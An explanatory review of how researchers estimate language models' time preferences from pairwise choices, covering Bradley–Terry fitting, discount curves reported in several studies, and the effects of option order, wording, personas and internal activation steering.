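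Evans and colleagues also showed people the same choices they had given their model and asked them to infer the preferences. Like the model, the participants explained the choices as systematic departures from optimal behaviour. The model's assumptions therefore resemble the ones people make about each other, which makes them a reasonable starting point. But the model and people may be wrong in the same way.

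If the list of biases is incomplete, the analyst may mistake an unlisted bias for a preference. Evans co-wrote a post warning that machine learning is good at predicting observable quantities but offers less assurance about unobservable ones, such as preferences. Someone who avoids the gym because they wrongly believe it closes at six might appear to dislike exercise, and more data from the same gym would not correct that inference.

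In narrower problems, an analyst can identify an imperfect agent's preferences under weaker assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies one-off yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where the preference is a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. It gives conditions under which an analyst can recover this trade-off exactly, even if the decision maker is suboptimal, and finds that recovery is easier when decisions are more uncertain. These decisions do not involve sequences of rewards, so the analyst does not have to separate immediate rewards from future ones.

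*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier models of human error, including that of Evans and colleagues, assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, and instead studies agents that are still learning. A new gym member who stops going after a month may be giving in to temptation, or may have learned that they dislike the gym. A model with hyperbolic discounting but no learning would have to explain both cases as temptation.

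## Estimating language models' time preferences from pairwise choices

A language model, a system trained to continue text, can answer the same question thousands of times in fresh sessions, without tiring or remembering its last answer. An analyst can therefore measure how often it takes each option. The usual way to turn such frequencies into a preference is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option y a score r(y) and sets the probability of choosing y over z at

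1/(1 + e^(−[r(y) − r(z)])).

Two options with equal scores are each chosen half the time. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other is chosen 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher is chosen 95 per cent. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Developers also fit this model to people's comparisons of answers when they train language models.

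### When the scores fit the choices

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when such scores exist. Each option must have a positive number h such that the odds of choosing y over z are h(y)/h(z). The odds of choosing x over z then equal the odds of choosing x over y times the odds of choosing y over z.

Suppose a language model chooses $200 in a year over $150 in six months 75 per cent of the time, and $150 in six months over $100 now 67 per cent of the time. These odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1 multiply to 6 to 1, so the model should choose $200 in a year over $100 now 86 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, no set of scores for the three options fits all three frequencies.

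Fitting still produces scores in such cases. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted probabilities are as close as possible to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighting each pair by how often the analyst asked about it. If the analyst asks the three questions equally often, the fitted probabilities are 65, 56 and 70 per cent. Asking the last question ten times as often as each of the others lowers its fitted probability from 70 to 62 per cent, so the same language model would seem less patient only because the mix of questions changed.

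More data do not remove this error. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was correct and 6.6 when it was not.

When the model is correct, the number of comparisons needed depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the difference between two options' scores. A pair with a margin of 2 stays in the right order unless the estimated margin is off by at least 2. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the options, and it is zero if the options split into two groups that the analyst never compares with each other. The bound on the squared error of the estimated margins is inversely proportional to connectivity. For typical models, the bound shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons, so with half the connectivity, the same guarantee requires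 four times as many comparisons.

### Which comparisons give a discount curve

Suppose a language model chooses between pairs of rewards drawn from a set of six: $40, $60, $80 and $100 now, $100 in one year, and $100 in five years. If immediate rewards are compared only with each other, and delayed rewards only with each other, the choices show whether the model prefers $100 in one year or in five, but not what either delayed reward is worth to it now. The analyst could add the same number to the scores of both delayed rewards without changing any prediction for these pairs. Estimating their present value requires at least one comparison between a delayed reward and an immediate one.

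Suppose the analyst adds such comparisons and the immediate amounts get scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, while the delayed rewards get 5 and 3. By interpolation, $100 in one year is worth about $90 now, and $100 in five years about $70. With linear utility, the discount weights are 0.9 and 0.7. An exponential agent with a weight of 0.9 at one year would have a weight of 0.59 at five, so these weights fall too slowly to be exponential. Interpolation requires each delayed reward to score between two of the immediate amounts. If $100 in five years lost to $40 every time, the analyst would learn only that its weight is below 0.4.

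For a finite list of options, connectivity corresponds to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix. With six rewards and the same total number of questions, comparing all pairs gives 7.5 times the connectivity of a chain, in which each reward is compared only with its neighbours, and twice that of a star, in which every other reward is compared only with one common reference. A chain or a star also has no closed loops, so Bradley–Terry scores can match any choice frequencies strictly between 0 and 1. The analyst then cannot detect the kind of contradiction in the three-reward example.

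Choice frequencies can identify the discount function when utility is unknown, but only under some assumptions about the noise. If the score of a dated reward is proportional to D(t)·u(x), and "nothing" is among the options, the analyst can calculate D(t) from score differences without knowing u. If the score is instead proportional to the logarithm of D(t)·u(x), raising both D and u to a power only rescales the scores, so δ is again unidentified.

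The method also needs some disagreement among the answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, point out that when the better option always wins, widening the gap between scores always improves the fit, so the best-fitting scores are infinite unless the analyst limits them. If a language model gives the same answer every time, its answers therefore show only which option it prefers, and the analyst has to look for the amount at which the answer changes.

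### Discount curves fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices and found the delayed amount that the model chose half the time. Dividing $1,000 by this amount gives the discount weight for that delay. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a hyperbola fitted the weights closely and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to have discount curves closer to a hyperbola.

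Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the curve alone does not establish this, because the weights also depend on k. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per month gives a payment in five years a weight of less than 2 per cent, while an exponential agent with δ = 0.99 per month gives it 55 per cent. The trend also excludes models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve. Every question included $1,000 now as an option, so the comparisons cannot show whether a model ranks two delayed payments consistently with its other choices.

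Earlier studies had found language models to be very impatient. According to *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-3.5 always took the earlier payment and compared amounts only when the dates were the same. Discount rates estimated from GPT's choices were 172 to 195 per cent a year in languages whose grammar marks the future weakly, and 195 to 221 per cent in languages that mark it strongly. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the hyperbolic formula to 217 settings with amounts up to $1,000 and delays from a month to 50 years. All the models it tested discounted more steeply than people.

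Later studies mostly found the opposite, but they used different prompts as well as newer models, so either could explain the change. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, what payment X in one year and what payment Y in ten years would be as attractive as $100 now. They ran 100 separate sessions per model and used the median answers. With linear utility, the quasi-hyperbolic formula gives

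δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX).

The paper reports that most models had higher β and δ than people in almost all of 53 countries. It also reports δ above 1 for four models, which would mean that payments gain value with delay. These δ values are very unlikely given the paper's own table, where the models' median answers ranged from $100 to $110 for one year and from $150 to $310 for ten. With such answers, the formula gives δ between 0.88 and 0.97. The β of 1.13 reported for Gemini is possible, since X = 100 and Y = 310 would give that value.

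The typical answers look more like interest calculations than time preferences. The median answer among the seven models was $105 for a one-year delay, which is 5 per cent interest, and $259 for a ten-year delay, which is $100 compounded at 10 per cent a year. Together these answers give δ = 0.90 and β = 1.05. The apparent bias towards the future (β above 1) could come from using two different interest rates.

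Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, fitted one surface to choices that varied both the delay d and the premium p for waiting:

P(later) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + b·d + c·p))).

If c is positive, an impatient agent has a negative b, so it needs a larger premium for a longer delay. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, showed the reverse even when it reasoned before answering, so no decreasing discount function describes its fitted choices. The larger Qwen3-8B had the expected slope, with weak discounting over short delays. In choices between lotteries, Qwen3-4B's utility was close to linear, which gives some support to assuming linear utility. But a prompt to feel fear made its utility more curved, and an analyst who still assumed linear utility could mistake part of the added curvature for a change in patience.

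### Two estimates from the same questions

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The estimated discount rate k was 0.0016 per day for Gemini and Claude, compared with 0.013 for people. At those rates, a payment loses half its value when it is delayed by about 625 days for the models and 77 days for people.

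They then kept each question's immediate amount and delay and searched for the later amount, up to 20 times the immediate amount, at which the answer switched. They did this with two Qwen3 models, using either a default prompt or a prompt to answer as a heroin-dependent patient.

| Model and prompt | k from the questionnaire | Searches that found a switch | Median k from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
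| Qwen3-4B, default | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin patient | 0.0041 | 24 of 27 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-8B, default | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin patient | 0.0025 | 9 of 27 | 0.002 |

Both models are much more patient than people when measured by the questionnaire, but less patient than people when measured by the search under the default prompt. The heroin prompt raises k for the 8B model in one method and lowers it in the other. Some of this disagreement may come from the search, because a halving search cannot recover from a wrong answer. The search medians also include only the searches that found a switch, which were at most a third of those for the 8B model.

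Reasoning before answering did not help the 4B model. With the default prompt, it reduced the number of searches that found a switch from 26 to 10. In one question the model chose $31 now over $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7 per day. Its reasoning had earlier included "potential inflation" as a reason to refuse $85. When answering as the heroin patient, it chose $47 now over $924 in 160 days but chose the delayed payment when it was $925, with almost the same reasoning both times.

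### Order, wording and persona

Language models sometimes pick whichever option comes first or is labeled with a certain letter. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A regardless of which one was listed as A. It always took the money when the amount rose to $10,000, and always the car when it fell to $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts a consistent choice of A as a tie, and this made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

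In June 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this with delayed payments. They gave 30 models 960 prompts each, offering a choice of $20,000 in six months or a larger payment, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year payment when the prompt set no deadline.

| Model | Ten-year payment listed second | Ten-year payment listed first |
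|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly picked whichever option was listed second, so averaging over both orders would make it seem almost indifferent, at 55 per cent. The first three models kept their preference when the order was swapped. GPT-5.4 also responded to the amount, taking the ten-year payment 62.5 per cent of the time at $100,000 and always at $300,000. With linear utility and exponential discounting, $20,000 in six months equals $100,000 in ten years at a rate of 18.5 per cent a year, so GPT-5.4's rate would be slightly below that. One pair of dates cannot show whether its discounting is exponential.

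Other prompts set a deadline of one, two or five years, by which only the six-month payment would arrive. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still took the ten-year payment about half the time, because it almost always picked the option listed first. Indifference is a poor explanation, since the ten-year payment is worthless by the deadline. Changing the amount had broken GPT-4o's tie, but raising the ten-year payment from $100,000 to $500,000 barely changed Qwen's choices.

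Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 took the six-month payment in all or nearly all of these cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models follow a crude rule, because they switch from the short-term to the long-term option at a deadline of exactly ten years. But an agent that checks whether the payment will arrive in time would switch at the same point. Moving the later payment to seven years would distinguish between the two explanations.

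Changes in wording affect some models less than others. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages, altered spelling and phrasing, and replaced the letters A and B with other labels. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these changes, but the tests covered general outcomes, not the discount curve. In the payment study, some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the scenario changed, for example from a personal decision to a committee's.

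In 2025, Mazyaki and colleagues tested how personas affect models' time preferences, using a list of eight choices between small payments a few weeks apart. They compared the discount factors of 12 models under instructions to be future-oriented and present-oriented. The largest possible gap was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. GPT-4o was less patient under the future-oriented instructions. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also became more patient as a finance minister and less patient in a disaster, but no model responded to being told that it lived in Iran, Europe or the United States. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o varied widely. The prompt asked only for the row at which the model would first switch to the later payment, so the answers could not show whether it would switch back.

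Choices that change with the persona a model is given are weaker evidence against a stable preference than choices that change with the order of the options. Swapping two options gives the model no reason to choose differently, whereas a model that becomes impatient when told to be present-oriented is following an instruction and may still have a stable preference when it isn't given a role.

Detecting preference reversals would need a separate test, such as the one in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), in which a model chooses between a small reward now and a larger one soon, then chooses again with both rewards moved into the distant future.

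### A real preference or an echo of human text

Mazeika and colleagues found that in the largest models they tested in 2025, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If the models only repeated scattered opinions from their training data, their choices should often contradict one another in this way. Tak and colleagues found that models satisfied the axioms of rational choice more often when they reasoned before answering.

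Interventions inside a model can change its time preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues located layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that carry information about time horizons. Adding a vector to the activations in one of these layers multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), found a direction inside several models that orders their choices between lotteries. Pushing a model along this direction towards risk-seeking also lowered its discount rate. They note that patience goes with risk aversion in people, so the models had not simply copied the human pattern.

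These interventions show that the models represent time and risk in a way that affects their answers, but not whose preference the models represent. A model that predicted a typical person's answer and gave it would also have internal directions that shift its answers.

The argument that language models echo human preferences rests partly on how closely their choices resemble people's. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that models share human framing effects in choices over time, including greater patience when the amounts are larger. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models six questions on which people's preferences typically depart from expected utility. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, and the newer and larger Claude 3 Opus did so on four. Bini, Cong and colleagues conjecture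 that training on human feedback is part of the reason.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model could achieve this just by choosing the life most people prefer. If 70 per cent of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it agrees with 70 per cent of them, while two people drawn at random agree only 58 per cent of the time.

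Models' written reasoning also contains stock phrases from human text. In the role of a heroin patient, Qwen3-8B chose to receive $54 in 117 days rather than the same amount immediately, and wrote that the delay might help with impulse control. Real heroin patients are less willing to wait than other people, so the model was repeating advice about recovery instead of reproducing the patients' choices.

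A preference that a model learned from human text could still be real, just as a person's thrift may come from their parents. Whether it is real matters less to an analyst than whether one discount function predicts the model's choices when the task changes. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that reframing the choice or altering a model's internal activations shifted its preferences in allocation games and a job-search task. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. This shows some agreement between stated preferences and open-ended answers, but none of those questions measured patience.

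A model can also write one preference and pick another. Qwen3-4B once wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later". An estimate of k from one-word answers may therefore poorly predict the advice the same model would give about saving. The most recent models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, were more stable under changes of order, but the tests covered hypothetical payments. A developer would have to test such a model on long tasks to find out whether it also accepts early losses for later gains there.
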